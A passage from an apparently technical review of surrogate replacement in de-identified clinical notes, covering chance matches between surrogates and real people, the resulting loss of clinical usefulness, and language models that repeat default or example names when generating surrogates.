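| Redacted first, then RANTEXT | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Redaction alone did little damage, while noise ruined much of the text. The best results with noise all needed an ε of at least 256, but Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical privacy guarantee fades above about 10. Even at ε = 10, if two original words are one unit apart, one could be *e*^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as the other to produce a given output. At ε = 8, the notes retained too few usable examples to train a model for the second task.

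The guarantee also applies to each word separately, but a patient's story spans many words. If two notes differ in ten words, the limits for all ten multiply, so an attacker can tell the notes apart much more easily than they could tell apart any single pair of words.

Redacting the notes with a language model before adding noise was the only combination that kept the share of leaked identifiers below 10%. Redacting first made the notes more useful with metric differential privacy on the first task but slightly less useful with RANTEXT. Miranda and colleagues measured leaked identifiers and did not ask anyone to recognize a patient. At the high ε values that kept the notes partly usable, many words would pass through unchanged, and a neighbor might still recognize a 67-year-old man with Parkinson's.

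## Surrogates that match real people

The software replaced Harold Quennell's name in his note with an invented one, Martin Albrecht of Fairhaven, but a real Martin Albrecht may live there. A match between a real person and a surrogate, or a combination of surrogates, is called a collision, and it can cause problems for that person.

In *Coincidental Generation*, Suchow and Gürkan (2023) argue that people who happen to resemble a generated record have a privacy interest in it, even if none of their data went into it. In their main example, synthetic portraits, a commercial face-recognition system mistook 144 of 1,000 invented faces for celebrities. A surrogate in a clinical note can do more damage than an invented face, because the medical history around it is real and belongs to another person.

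### What a collision can do

A shared full name is usually harmless. *Animarium* (2026), a technical report on a simulated population built from Italian statistics, acknowledges that its invented names will match real ones and argues that "a name individuates no one". That is true of a common name like John Smith, but not of a name that only one family has. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) says that repeating a common first name or surname carries little risk, but repeating a full name carries more.

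A match on several details is more serious, because people treat it as proof of identity. If the real Martin Albrecht of Fairhaven is also 67, an employer who reads the note could conclude that he has Parkinson's. Yogarajan and colleagues list psychiatric disease, HIV and cancer among the conditions patients do not want associated with them, and a false association could hurt someone as much as a true one.

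Institutions already act on coincidental matches. Charpentier and Coulmont (2017), in *We are not alone! (at least, most of us)*, mention people who receive a namesake's fine or cannot board a plane because a known terrorist has the same name. One proposal for cleaning American voter rolls would delete the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, estimated that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. To avoid such mix-ups, the hospital system Harris Health tells staff in *Verifying Patient Identification* to check a further identifier, such as an address or record number, when patients share a name and birth date.

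A surrogate phone number or email address can cause trouble even if nobody misreads the note, because it may belong to a real person. *De-Identification of French Unstructured Clinical Notes for Machine Learning Tasks* suggests replacing a phone number with any random one. If 40% of the numbers in an area code are in service, about 40% of the random surrogates with that area code will reach a stranger. Chatbots also sometimes give out strangers' numbers.

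Newer tools do this with other identifiers too. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes software that replaces personal details in a user's question before sending it to a chatbot. The software generates social security numbers in the correct format and credit card numbers that pass the standard validity check, so some may belong to real people. When the user asks about nearby shops or services, it changes the house number by 2 to 8, which may produce a neighbor's address. It switches to full replacement if the question mentions a sensitive subject such as HIV or abortion, so it should not link the neighbor to such a subject.

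### The expected number of matches

The number of collisions depends on how much the surrogates overlap with the values that real people have. Let *M* be the size of the population, *p*(*v*) the share of people who have the value *v*, and *q*(*v*) the chance that the software picks *v* as a surrogate. About *M* × *p*(*v*) people have that value. Averaging over everything the software might pick gives

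expected matches per surrogate = *M* × Σ *p*(*v*)*q*(*v*).

If 1 person in 50,000 has the surrogate's full name, a region of 500,000 people contains 10 namesakes. Adding a random birth date from an 80-year span (about 29,220 days) cuts the expected number of matches per surrogate to 10/29,220, or about 34 for every 100,000 surrogates.

A clinical note is more likely to give an age and a town than a full birth date, and those are easier to match by chance:

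| What has to match | Calculation | Expected matches per 100,000 surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | 500,000 / 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Full name and birth date | 10 / 29,220 | 34 |
| Full name, age and a town of 20,000 people | (20,000 / 50,000) / 80 | 500 |

By this estimate, 1 note in 200 would describe someone with the same name and age in the town it mentions.

Real names are also far less evenly spread than the example assumes. In American voter data, 100 full names belong to 1.02 million people, according to Good Authority's *Pence’s voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations*. Charpentier and Coulmont found that half of Ohio's 7.8 million voters share a full name with another voter in the state. Extrapolating to a population of 320 million, they estimated that 95.1% of people would have a namesake.

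Common names therefore produce most of the collisions. *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy* (2018) reports that one Houston health system had 2,488 records for patients named Maria Garcia, 231 of which shared a birth date. Some were probably duplicates, but chance alone would produce about 200 if the birth dates were spread evenly over 80 years. If every record is a different woman, a surrogate Maria Garcia with a random birth date has about an 8% chance of matching a real patient there, roughly 250 times the rate in the example.

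A generator that favors common names, like the one used for the Dutch test set, is more likely to produce surrogates that match real people. One that favors rare names produces fewer matches, but each matching name belongs to fewer people.

### Collisions in Scottish patient data

Farrow, Wilde and colleagues (2022), in *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data*, directly counted surrogates that matched real people. They applied surrogate replacement to the records of 169,964 patients in five Scottish cohorts, then compared the results with real patients from the same region. They found 94 potential misidentifications, or 0.06%.

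| Fields that matched | Matches | Per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, birth date and postcode | 85 | 50 |
| Forename, surname and postcode | 5 | 2.9 |
| Forename, surname and birth date | 3 | 1.8 |
| Not stated | 1 | 0.6 |

The 85 matches are about what chance would produce if the software picked real postcodes. If 30 people live in a typical postcode, about 15 of them have the right sex, so the expected match rate is 15/29,220, or about 51 per 100,000.

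Such a match might not mislead a human reader, because the surrogate name would be wrong for the real person, but it could mislead software that links records without using names. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* examined false links between different children in English hospital records. In 110 of 176 cases, the sex, birth date and postcode agreed while the NHS number was missing or different. Same-sex twins who live together share all three details, which may explain many of these errors.

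The three matches on full name and birth date are the most likely to mislead a reader. Their rate was 1.8 per 100,000, far below the 34 per 100,000 in the worked example. With so few matches, the true rate is uncertain, probably between 0.4 and 5.2. If the region had 500,000 patients, a rate of 1.8 would mean that surrogates had about 0.5 namesakes on average, compared with ten in the example.

The rate may be low because the surrogate names came from a list that did not resemble local names, which would make the overlap between *p* and *q* small. The comparison group may also have been smaller than 500,000. Another possibility is that the software drew first names and surnames separately. Charpentier and Coulmont show that the two are not independent in real populations, since families with a given surname tend to choose some first names over others, so drawing them separately creates many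 combinations that few or no people have. Farrow and colleagues do not give the size of the regional population or the source of the surrogates, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

The study has only appeared as a conference abstract, and it covers structured data, with separate fields for details such as name and birth date. Free text also contains ages, towns, jobs and relatives' names, any of which could make a coincidental match more convincing. The abstract also gives no baseline. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* describes a test that requires synthetic records to duplicate real ones no more often than one set of real records duplicates another. A similar comparison would show whether surrogates match real patients more often than unrelated patients match each other.

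Farrow and colleagues call the rate acceptably low. That is reasonable for their setting, a secure platform where, according to *Introducing a new Trusted Research Environment*, approved projects can develop medical AI. Few people see the surrogates there, and they know the data has been altered. If a hospital published the same records, far more readers could recognize a name.

### Collisions within one release

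A surrogate can also match another patient in the same data. In the simplest case, two patients receive the same surrogate, which can merge their histories. If software picks names uniformly at random from 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames, a release with 10,000 patients will contain about 50 pairs of patients with the same full name.

Software can avoid reusing a surrogate by keeping a list of those it has used. Jathanna's tool does this within each conversation, and after 50 failed attempts to find an unused surrogate, it adds four random characters to make one unique. Jathanna calls these surrogates "collision-resistant", but the tool checks them only against one another, not against real people.

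Loose name matching also gives different people the same surrogate. The software tested in *The Text Beside the Image* ignores titles and punctuation, so two unrelated people recorded as "Dr. Weber" and "weber" share one. In a large set of emails from the energy company Enron, 17.3% of the surrogates for organizations had this kind of collision.

Even with format-preserving encryption, one patient's surrogate record number can be another patient's real one. There are 10 million seven-digit numbers, so if a hospital has assigned 500,000 of them, about 5% of the surrogates will be real patients' numbers. An employee who looked up Harold's surrogate number, 8830516, could open a stranger's chart and assume that the note belonged in it.

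### Disclaimers and the wallet-card number

The Alabama group's software, BRATsynthetic, begins each file with a notice that synthetic text has replaced the identifying information and that any match with a real person is unintentional. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* explains that the notice is meant to reduce legal risk, because accidental matches can happen with any kind of surrogate.

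A notice makes readers doubt the leaked names as much as the surrogates, so it does not interfere with hiding in plain sight. But it protects a namesake only if people see it and take it seriously. A paragraph copied from the file would not include the notice, and record-linkage software would probably ignore it.

Labeling an identifier as a sample does not always stop people from using it. In 1938 the E. H. Ferree company, a wallet manufacturer in Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in its wallets to show that a real one would fit. A company executive chose to print the actual number of his secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher, which was 078-05-1120. The sample was half the size of a real card, printed in red, and marked "specimen" across its face, but many buyers still adopted the number as their own.

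In 1943, 5,755 people were using Whitcher's number, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*, named for the chain that sold the wallets. Over the years, more than 40,000 people reported the number as their own. The agency canceled it and gave Whitcher a new one, but the FBI still came to her home to ask about it. Twelve people were still using the old number in 1977.

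Whitcher's number was a real identifier used as sample text, so a random surrogate would be less likely to cause trouble on that scale. A surrogate that matches a real person's number could still end up in a database, and that person would have no way of knowing where it came from.

### Checking surrogates against a register

A hospital could compare its surrogates with a list of real people and reject any that match. Suchow and Gürkan note that companies routinely search existing trademarks before adopting a new logo. They consider a similar check impossible for faces, because it would require a vast database of people's identities, which would be unethical to build. For names, a hospital could use its existing patient index, but a surrogate that matches none of its patients may still match someone else in town.

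Hiding in plain sight works partly because some surrogates match real people by name alone, so rejecting every such name would defeat the purpose of surrogates. In the earlier example of 960 surrogates and 40 leaks, suppose that all of them are names and an attacker looks them up in a local directory. If the hospital had rejected every surrogate that appears in the directory, the attacker would find only the 40 leaks. If most surrogates have namesakes in the directory, the attacker would find hundreds of names, with the leaks hidden among them.

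Avoiding familiar names can also make surrogates less believable. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that when language models writing German stories could not use familiar names, the share of characters with names found in a Berlin birth register fell from 42.7% to 8.7%.

The hospital could avoid most of this conflict by rejecting a surrogate only when several fields, such as full name and birth date, match the same real person. At 34 matches per 100,000, fewer than one of the 960 surrogates would match by chance on average, so rejecting matches would barely reduce the cover. A note that combines a name with an age and a town needs a separate check because matches on those fields are more common.

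### Values that belong to nobody

Some values cannot belong to a real person. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, reserves 1,000 phone numbers in each of many area codes for television and radio dramas, and a range starting with 01632, which belongs to no real area. Phone companies cannot give these numbers to customers, who might otherwise be flooded with calls. BBC's *The 20,000 fake phone numbers* mentions Americans whose number includes 867-5309, the title of a 1981 song. It also warns that some American numbers starting with 555, the traditional prefix in films, are active.

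Similar options exist for other identifiers. The internet domain example.com is reserved for documentation, so an email address there will not reach a stranger's inbox. The US government does not issue social security numbers that begin with 000 or 666. Bao and colleagues recommend masking most of an email address or ID number with x's, because a realistic surrogate might match a real person.

An invented number can cause confusion if it looks valid. In 1940 the Social Security Board printed the made-up number 219-09-9999 on the cover of a pamphlet. In 1962 a woman went to the agency's office in Provo, Utah, to complain that her employer would not accept the number, and showed the pamphlet to prove it was hers.

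The larger problem is that a value known to belong to nobody is recognizable as fake. Ofcom's *Telecoms numbering* offers a public list of protected numbers, including the drama ranges, so that phone companies can block calls that claim to come from them. An attacker could download it too. If every surrogate phone number in a release came from that list, the attacker would know that any other phone number was a leak, just as they would after redaction.

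Every term in the formula is zero or positive, so the expected number of matches can be zero only if the software never picks a value that a real person has. Anyone who knows which values real people have can then separate the surrogates from the leaks, unless the list of unused values is kept secret. The private lists that Osborne and colleagues suggest would avoid both problems only if no real person had the values on them.

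A hospital can use realistic surrogates for some types of identifier and reserved or masked values for others. Taggers often miss names, so realistic surrogates are needed to hide the names that leak, and a surrogate that merely shares a real person's name usually does little harm. Taggers tend to catch phone numbers, email addresses and social security numbers because their formats are predictable, so there are fewer leaks to hide. A surrogate that matches a real one can also reach or implicate a particular person, so reserved or masked values are usually better for these identifiers. The tagger will still occasionally miss a patient's phone number, and an attacker could then recognize it as real and call it.

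## What replacement does to the usefulness of the text

Hospitals replace identifiers so that researchers can use the notes, but replacement can damage the information researchers need. If the tagger mistakes a clinical word for an identifier, Harold Quennell's Parkinson's might become "Lindqvist's". Even when a surrogate correctly replaces an identifier, it can change an important fact, for example by turning a 67-year-old into a 34-year-old. Replacement can also change the language of a whole collection, so software trained on it learns patterns that real notes do not share.

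Most experiments have found that replacement does little harm, but most of them tested tasks that barely use identifiers.

### Clinical words replaced by mistake

Deleger, Molnar and colleagues built a tagger at Cincinnati Children's Hospital and listed its mistakes in *Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification* (2012). It mistook the "Sheehy" in "Sheehy tube" for a person and pain scores such as "2/10" for dates. The 49-day date shift in Harold's note would turn that score into 3/30.

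Surrogates also make such mistakes harder to notice. A reader can see that something is missing from "Hx [NAME]", but "Hx Lindqvist's" looks like a disease the reader hasn't heard of.

To find out how much the mistakes matter, Deleger and colleagues had annotators mark the medication names in 1,655 notes, then trained and tested extraction software on several versions of the text.

| Version of the notes | Precision | Recall | F score (both combined) |
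|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Tagger, then surrogates | 96.4% | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| Tagger, then asterisks | 96.3% | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Identifiers marked by hand, then asterisks | 96.4% | 89.5% | 92.8% |

When surrogates replaced the identifiers, the software missed about one more medication name in every 300, a difference that could be due to chance. The tagger made few mistakes, since 95% of the items it flagged were identifiers. It was trained on notes from the same hospital, and a tagger trained elsewhere could do more damage to the text. Deleger and colleagues also cautioned that the result might differ for other tasks.

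Berg, Henriksson and Dalianis tested much less precise taggers in 2020. They de-identified several sets of Swedish notes and used them to train software that recognizes clinical terms, such as drugs and disorders, according to *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2022). Berg's team ran the tagger at five settings. The most cautious had 96% precision and 93% recall. The most aggressive found 99.9% of the identifiers, but only 13% of the words it flagged were identifiers, and it marked about a third of all clinical terms for replacement.

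Of the four methods compared, replacing identifiers with surrogates did the least damage to the text's usefulness. Replacing them with labels or X's did slightly more. Deleting every sentence that contained an identifier did the most, because identifiers and diagnoses often appear in the same sentence. Two-thirds of the sentences that gave an age also mentioned a disorder.

Losses stayed fairly small even at a middle setting with 45% precision and 99.5% recall, unless the team deleted whole sentences. A hospital may therefore be able to accept many more false alarms to reduce leaks. But some of the false alarms in the study probably changed the text very little, because the surrogate software kept ordinary words such as "hospital" when the tagger flagged the name of a clinic or ward.

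Averages can also hide the loss of a particular disease. Berg's team ran the tagger on 100 sentences for each of 12 conditions named after people. Every setting, including the most cautious, classified Sjögren's, von Willebrand's and Graves' as surnames regardless of context. Parkinson's, which appeared 11 times in the tagger's training notes, was mistaken for a surname less often. If 20 of 1,000 patients have Sjögren's syndrome and the tagger replaces the word every time, software that assigns each patient one diagnosis would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy, but a researcher searching for Sjögren's would find none of those patients.

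### What doctors thought of the mistakes

Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, measured how often mistaken removals matter clinically. They ran the language model Llama 3.3 and several older tools on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists and on 2,000 MIMIC discharge summaries. For each of three tools on each collection, they sampled 500 words that the tool had wrongly removed or changed. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each change affected clinical information. Physicians then rated a change as serious if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

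The last column below gives the estimated number of harmful changes per document, assuming the share of harmful changes in the sample holds for all the words the tool wrongly changed.

| Notes | Tool | Harmful changes in 500 | Serious | Estimated harmful changes per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify, modified | 22 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 4.1 |
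| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 2.1 |
| MIMIC summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 13.9 |
| MIMIC summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 4.3 |
| MIMIC summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 12.6 |

On the referral letters, Llama's mistakes were the most likely to matter, but it made so few that it probably did the least damage overall. On the MIMIC summaries, ClinicalBERT did the least damage, but it had an advantage there because its developers had trained it on MIMIC.

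The harmful changes included lost doses and the loss of "stop" from "stop smoking". An ordinary tagger only marks words, but Llama wrote out the whole note again, so it could alter text unrelated to identifiers.

These tools redacted the notes, so the counts leave out any harm from the surrogates themselves.

### Surrogates that change a clinical fact

Replacing a real age with a false one would damage the text even if the tagger were perfect. Bao and colleagues measured this damage with 250 Spanish case reports. They tested whether three small language models could identify which of eight broad disease categories each patient had a diagnosis in, and whether the models could still determine the patient's sex and age group. The table gives the range of changes from the original text across the three models, in percentage points.

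| Version | Diagnosis | Sex | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian Layer surrogates | −0.2 to +0.5 | 0.0 to +0.8 | −2.4 to +2.0 |
| Faker surrogates, with random ages | −0.4 to +0.2 | −1.2 to +0.4 | −23.0 to −14.1 |
| Redaction | −0.3 to 0.0 | −6.5 to −0.4 | −7.3 to −5.2 |

Diagnosis accuracy hardly changed in any version, but replacing ages with random ones lowered age-group accuracy by 14 to 23 points. Redaction did less harm, probably because a model is more likely to use other clues, such as a mention of retirement or a school, when the age is blank than when it is false.

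The test probably understates the damage from random ages. Guardian Layer left nearly half of the identifiers in these reports unchanged, and the other two versions appear to have altered only the identifiers that it replaced. Across all the study's test sets, it replaced only about 40% of the ages. Software that randomized every age would presumably lower accuracy further. The unchanged ages also make Guardian Layer's own result look better, since a model could often read the true age.

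A hospital can avoid most of this loss by leaving ages up to 89 unchanged, as SHIELD does. Bao and colleagues recommend that any value with clinical meaning stay consistent with the rest of the record.

### The language that software learns

Even when each surrogate is correct on its own, a collection of notes with surrogates can differ from real notes. Yeniterzi, Aberdeen and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of personal identifier resynthesis on clinical text de-identification*, measured how this affects taggers. They used two versions of the records of more than 500 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one with the real identifiers and one with surrogates. They trained the MIST tagger on each version and tested it on both.

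| Identifiers in the training records | Identifiers in the test records | F score |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.960 |
| Surrogates | Surrogates | 0.980 |
| Real | Surrogates | 0.862 |
| Surrogates | Real | 0.728 |

For the tagger trained on real identifiers, most of the fall from 0.960 to 0.862 came from a 16-point drop in recall. Precision, inferred from the scores, fell only from about 94% to 91%. The tagger was still usually right about what it flagged, but it missed many surrogates that did not resemble the identifiers it was trained on.

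The last row matters most to anyone who trains a tagger on public data, because public collections such as the i2b2 records and SHIELD contain surrogates. A developer who trains on one of these collections and tests on other notes from it would see a score like the 0.980 in the second row, but the score could fall toward 0.728 when a hospital runs the same tagger on its own notes. Yeniterzi and colleagues explain that replacement makes the text more regular and less realistic. A tagger can learn those regularities and then fail on real notes that lack them.

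A later check was more reassuring. The i2b2 organizers had made surrogate names by rearranging syllables from real ones, and *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* reports that replacing them with the names of real hospitals and inventors barely changed a tagger's results. But the researchers replaced the names in both the training and the test records, so they did not test how a tagger trained on one style of name performs on the other.

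Newer taggers may handle real notes better, though not reliably. One transformer trained on i2b2 records found nearly all the names in real British notes, while another missed most names in notes from Toronto. Differences in layout and vocabulary could explain much of that gap, so neither result isolates the effect of surrogates.

#### Swedish language models

Software that does not look for identifiers seems much less sensitive to the shift. Vakili and colleagues continued training a general Swedish version of BERT on 17.9 gigabytes of notes from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. They trained one model on the original notes, one on notes with surrogates, and one on notes without any sentence in which the tagger had found an identifier. Removing those sentences cut the data by about 19%. They then trained each model further on six clinical tasks and recorded its F score on each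 task.

| Task | General model | Original notes | Surrogates | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Finding identifiers | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Finding clinical terms | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Judging how certain diagnoses are, for a whole text | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Finding diagnoses and judging their certainty | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.672 |
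| Deciding whether a drug caused a condition | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.199 |

Training on clinical notes improved every score, and the version with surrogates kept almost all of the improvement even though many of the replacements were mistakes. If the tagger was as precise on the whole collection as on its test notes, about 9 million of its 84 million flags marked the wrong words or gave the wrong type of identifier. With 364 million training sentences, the model evidently had enough intact text to learn how doctors write.

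The drug task provides little evidence either way because every model scored below 0.2, leaving little room for a drop. Deleting sentences did the most harm on the task of finding identifiers, which is unsurprising because the model trained with this method had far fewer identifiers in its clinical notes.

Vakili and colleagues changed only the notes used for general training and left the original identifiers in the smaller datasets for the six tasks. In *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De-Identification*, Vakili and Dalianis (2022) put surrogates into the training data for three Swedish tasks and found no significant deterioration either. They also asked people to evaluate de-identified text, and the errors bothered the evaluators less than expected.

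### Why one task cannot stand for the rest

Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that the Stockholm notes contain about 1.6 identifiers per 100 words. Software that extracts drugs or diagnoses can ignore nearly all of them. Bao and colleagues point out that an unchanged score after replacement can mean either that the surrogates preserved the relevant information or that the task didn't depend on the identifiers.

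Adding a redacted version to the experiment helps separate these explanations. Blanking out the identifiers did no harm in the medication and diagnosis tests, so those tests could not show whether the surrogates preserved anything useful. The age test could, because redaction lowered its scores. Researchers can also choose a task that should depend on the replaced details. Osborne's group did this in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* by testing whether software could tell whom a finding concerns and when it happened, but they acknowledge that they covered only a limited set of tasks.

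Automatic measures of clinical loss can be just as insensitive. One predicts diagnosis codes from a note before and after de-identification and checks how many agree. Aghakasiri and colleagues compared its scores with the share of sentences that people judged clinically unchanged. The correlation was −0.34 on the referral letters and 0.04 on the MIMIC summaries, while a useful measure would have a correlation close to 1. A lost detail about a patient's job or family history can affect treatment without changing any diagnosis code.

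Their own measure uses a language model to judge whether each short passage has lost clinical information. Its correlations were better, at 0.78 and 0.40. But they instruct the model not to count the removal of a test's date as a loss, so even this measure would overlook a ruined timeline.

Whether surrogates are good enough therefore depends on the research question:

| Research question | What it depends on | Effect of replacement |
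|---|---|---|
| Which drugs did the patient take? | Clinical terms | Little, unless the tagger mistakes a drug for a name |
| Did the patient return within 30 days? | Intervals | None with one date offset per patient, severe with a separate offset for each date |
| Did admissions rise during a heat wave? | Calendar dates | Different offsets for different patients spread the rise over months |
| How do patients over 90 fare? | Exact ages | A cap at 89 merges them with younger patients |
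| Do cases cluster near a factory? | Places | Randomly chosen towns scatter the cluster |
| Does a disease run in the family? | Relationships | Merged or split identities can connect the wrong people |

The same date-shifting rule can suit one study and ruin another. Suppose a heat wave raises admissions for a single week, and each patient's dates then move by between 3 and 90 days. Every patient's length of stay remains correct, but the rise in admissions spreads across about 13 weeks and may disappear into ordinary variation.

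Family relationships matter most in records about them, such as child protection reports. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* describes a replacement method built around these relationships. The software found at least 92% of the names, addresses and phone numbers in its evaluation set. Those figures measure only detection. Software could find every name in a report and still replace them in a way that leaves a reader unable to tell whether "Martin" is the child's father or uncle.

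A hospital that still has the original notes can check a planned study by running the same analysis on the original and surrogate notes before researchers rely on the surrogates. If readmission rates agree but the results for each age group do not, the hospital can change only its rule for replacing ages.

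## Language models as generators of surrogates

The generators described so far follow fixed rules to pick a name from a list, shift a date or encrypt a number. A language model can use the rest of the note. It can infer that a patient called Robin is a man from the pronoun "he", or that "Joe" is short for Joseph, and write surrogates to match. But it writes some names far more often than others, and these are not the names most common among real people.

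### Surrogates that fit the context

Serenari and Lee (2025), in *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services*, trained a small model to replace personal details in a question before it reaches a chatbot. If a user asks about the weather in Palo Alto, the model can substitute San Jose. The answer will still be useful because the two cities are close, whereas a randomly chosen city could be on another continent.

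They report that their model made a fifth as many "utility errors" as earlier tools. However, they count an error whenever a tool replaces a detail that the answer depends on, even if the replacement is as apt as San Jose, so a tool scores better by leaving such details alone. Their annotators judged that the answers depended on 267 of the 290 cities and countries in the test questions. A hospital can't leave a patient's town in a note, so the result is weak evidence for clinical use.

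Bao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much could be gained by fitting surrogates better to their context. Two of them examined a sample of 197 Guardian Layer surrogates and agreed that 12 contradicted the context, for example the patient's sex or stated age.

### Sadani and Kumar's pipeline

Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, built a system that runs on an ordinary computer, so the original text never has to leave it. It works in five steps:

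1. OpenAI's Privacy Filter marks the identifiers.
2. The software groups identical strings, so that a repeated name gets the same surrogate each time.
3. Bonsai-1.7B, a small language model, proposes surrogates for names, addresses and dates.
4. Faker supplies values with a fixed pattern, such as phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers.
5. The software inserts the surrogates into the text.

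They tested it on 100 synthetic forms, such as payslips, bank statements and insurance documents, from the United States, India, Germany, Mexico, Japan and China. They compared it with labels and with a version that used Faker for everything. In all three cases, 24.9% of the true identifiers remained in the output word for word. This figure depends on the detector, not on how convincing the surrogates are, because the later steps change only what the detector has marked.

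OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has 98% recall on a public benchmark, but Sadani and Kumar measured 63% on synthetic documents that come with the model, and Burkin measured about 30% in clinical tests. OpenAI warns that performance may vary with language, naming conventions and subject area.

#### How everyone became Alice Johnson

To get a surrogate, the software prompts Bonsai with three pairs of real and fake values, followed by a new real value, and the model fills in the fake one. The first version always used the same three examples, one English, one Japanese and one Spanish. For many inputs, the model copied a fake value from the prompt.

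| Original | Fixed examples | Rotating examples |
|---|---|---|
| 杨娟 (Yang Juan) | Alice Johnson | 李伟 (Li Wei) |
| 山田太郎 (Yamada Taro) | Alice Johnson | 郑强 (Zheng Qiang) |
| Müller-Schulz | Alice Johnson | Anna Becker |
| 11-Jul-1998 | 03/15/1985 | 05-Aug-2003 |

The software's automatic check did not catch this, because it rejected only answers that were empty, contained nothing but punctuation, or repeated the original.

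Sadani and Kumar first suspected that compression caused the failures, since Bonsai stores each weight in about one bit. They ran five of the failed prompts on a version with 1.58 bits per weight and got identical answers, so they blamed the prompt. But 1.58 bits is still extreme compression, and they did not try an uncompressed model, so compression may have contributed.

They fixed this by writing a separate list of examples for each language. The software guesses a name's language from its characters, then uses a hash of the name to choose three examples from that language's list, so the examples vary between names but stay the same for any one name. After this change, all 482 requests produced an answer that passed the check.

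The model was still copying in the last column of the table, although the output looks much better. Li Wei, Zheng Qiang and Anna Becker all appear in the lists of examples. Zheng Qiang is a Chinese name given to a Japanese person, because the software treats any name written only in Chinese characters as Chinese. Li Wei, usually a man's name, replaced Yang Juan, usually a woman's. The model could not check the person's gender in the document, because the prompt contained only the name and the examples. The pipeline therefore does not use a language model's main advantage, its ability to read the surrounding text.

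#### Why variety beat naturalness

Sadani and Kumar measured naturalness by perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. The pipeline's text was more natural by this measure, scoring 69.9 to Faker's 84.0. The measure is a rough guide, though, since forms full of labels scored 39.4, lower than either. The pipeline also took 41 seconds per document, compared with less than two for Faker alone.

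They then trained taggers on 160 English documents in each version and tested them on 40 documents with the original values.

| Training text | Distinct names in 274 mentions | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | Not reported | 92.3% | 0.908 |
| Faker only | 31 | 34.7% | 0.506 |
| Language model and Faker | 10 | 21.5% | 0.346 |
| Labels | None | 0% | 0 |

The tagger trained on the more natural text performed worse. A tagger that repeatedly sees the same ten names can learn those names instead of the features that identify a name, such as its position on the form, and then miss names it has never seen. The five most common surrogates were Jennifer Wong, Linda Vasquez, Michael O'Brien, David Kim and Priya Krishnamurthy. All five came from the English examples, where they served as the *real* names to be replaced. Since that list contains only eight pairs, a model that copies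 from it can produce at most 16 names.

The language model does not explain the whole gap. Phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers came from Faker in both versions, yet the pipeline's text contained only 59 distinct values of these types and the Faker version's contained 106. The software restarted Faker's random sequence for every document, and in the pipeline these values came from an earlier, more repetitive part of the sequence. These types make up 590 of the 1,046 identifiers in the training text, so a programming choice may have caused a good part of the difference. The restarts probably also explain why Faker produced only 31 names from lists that hold thousands, so an outside list used properly might have had a larger advantage over the language model.

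### Default names

Larger models repeat names even without examples to copy. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave each of 20 model versions 30 prompts asking for a fictional expert, such as a marine biologist or a historian of Rome, and counted the names.

| Model | Most notable name | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Elena Vasquez | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Elena Vasquez | 30% |
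| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Elena Vasquez | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Elena Vasquez | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Elena Vasquez | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Elena Vasquez | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Aris Thorne | 93% |
| GPT models, highest rate | Elara Voss | 23% |

The rates fell in later Claude versions, though not steadily. With 30 prompts, a measured rate of 66% could reflect a true rate of about 47% to 83%, and a measured rate of 6% could reflect a true rate of about 1% to 22%. The drop from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is real, but the difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could be chance. Brzozowski and Chung believe that Anthropic suppressed the name deliberately, but a change in training data could have had the same effect. A model that stops using one default name may also adopt another that nobody is counting yet.

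Some names also tend to appear together. When the prompts asked for two scientists, Sonnet 4 included Elena Vasquez in 60% of its answers and Marcus Chen in 30%. Both appeared in 23%, only slightly more than the 18% expected by chance. The link is clearer in Sonnet 4.5, where every answer with Marcus Chen also included Elena Vasquez. If a model did the same when writing surrogates, a patient and a doctor in the same note could receive a recognizable pair of names.

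Marcus Chen is also the first fake name in Sadani and Kumar's English examples. They disclose that Claude helped them write the paper and run the experiments, but they don't say where the example names came from.

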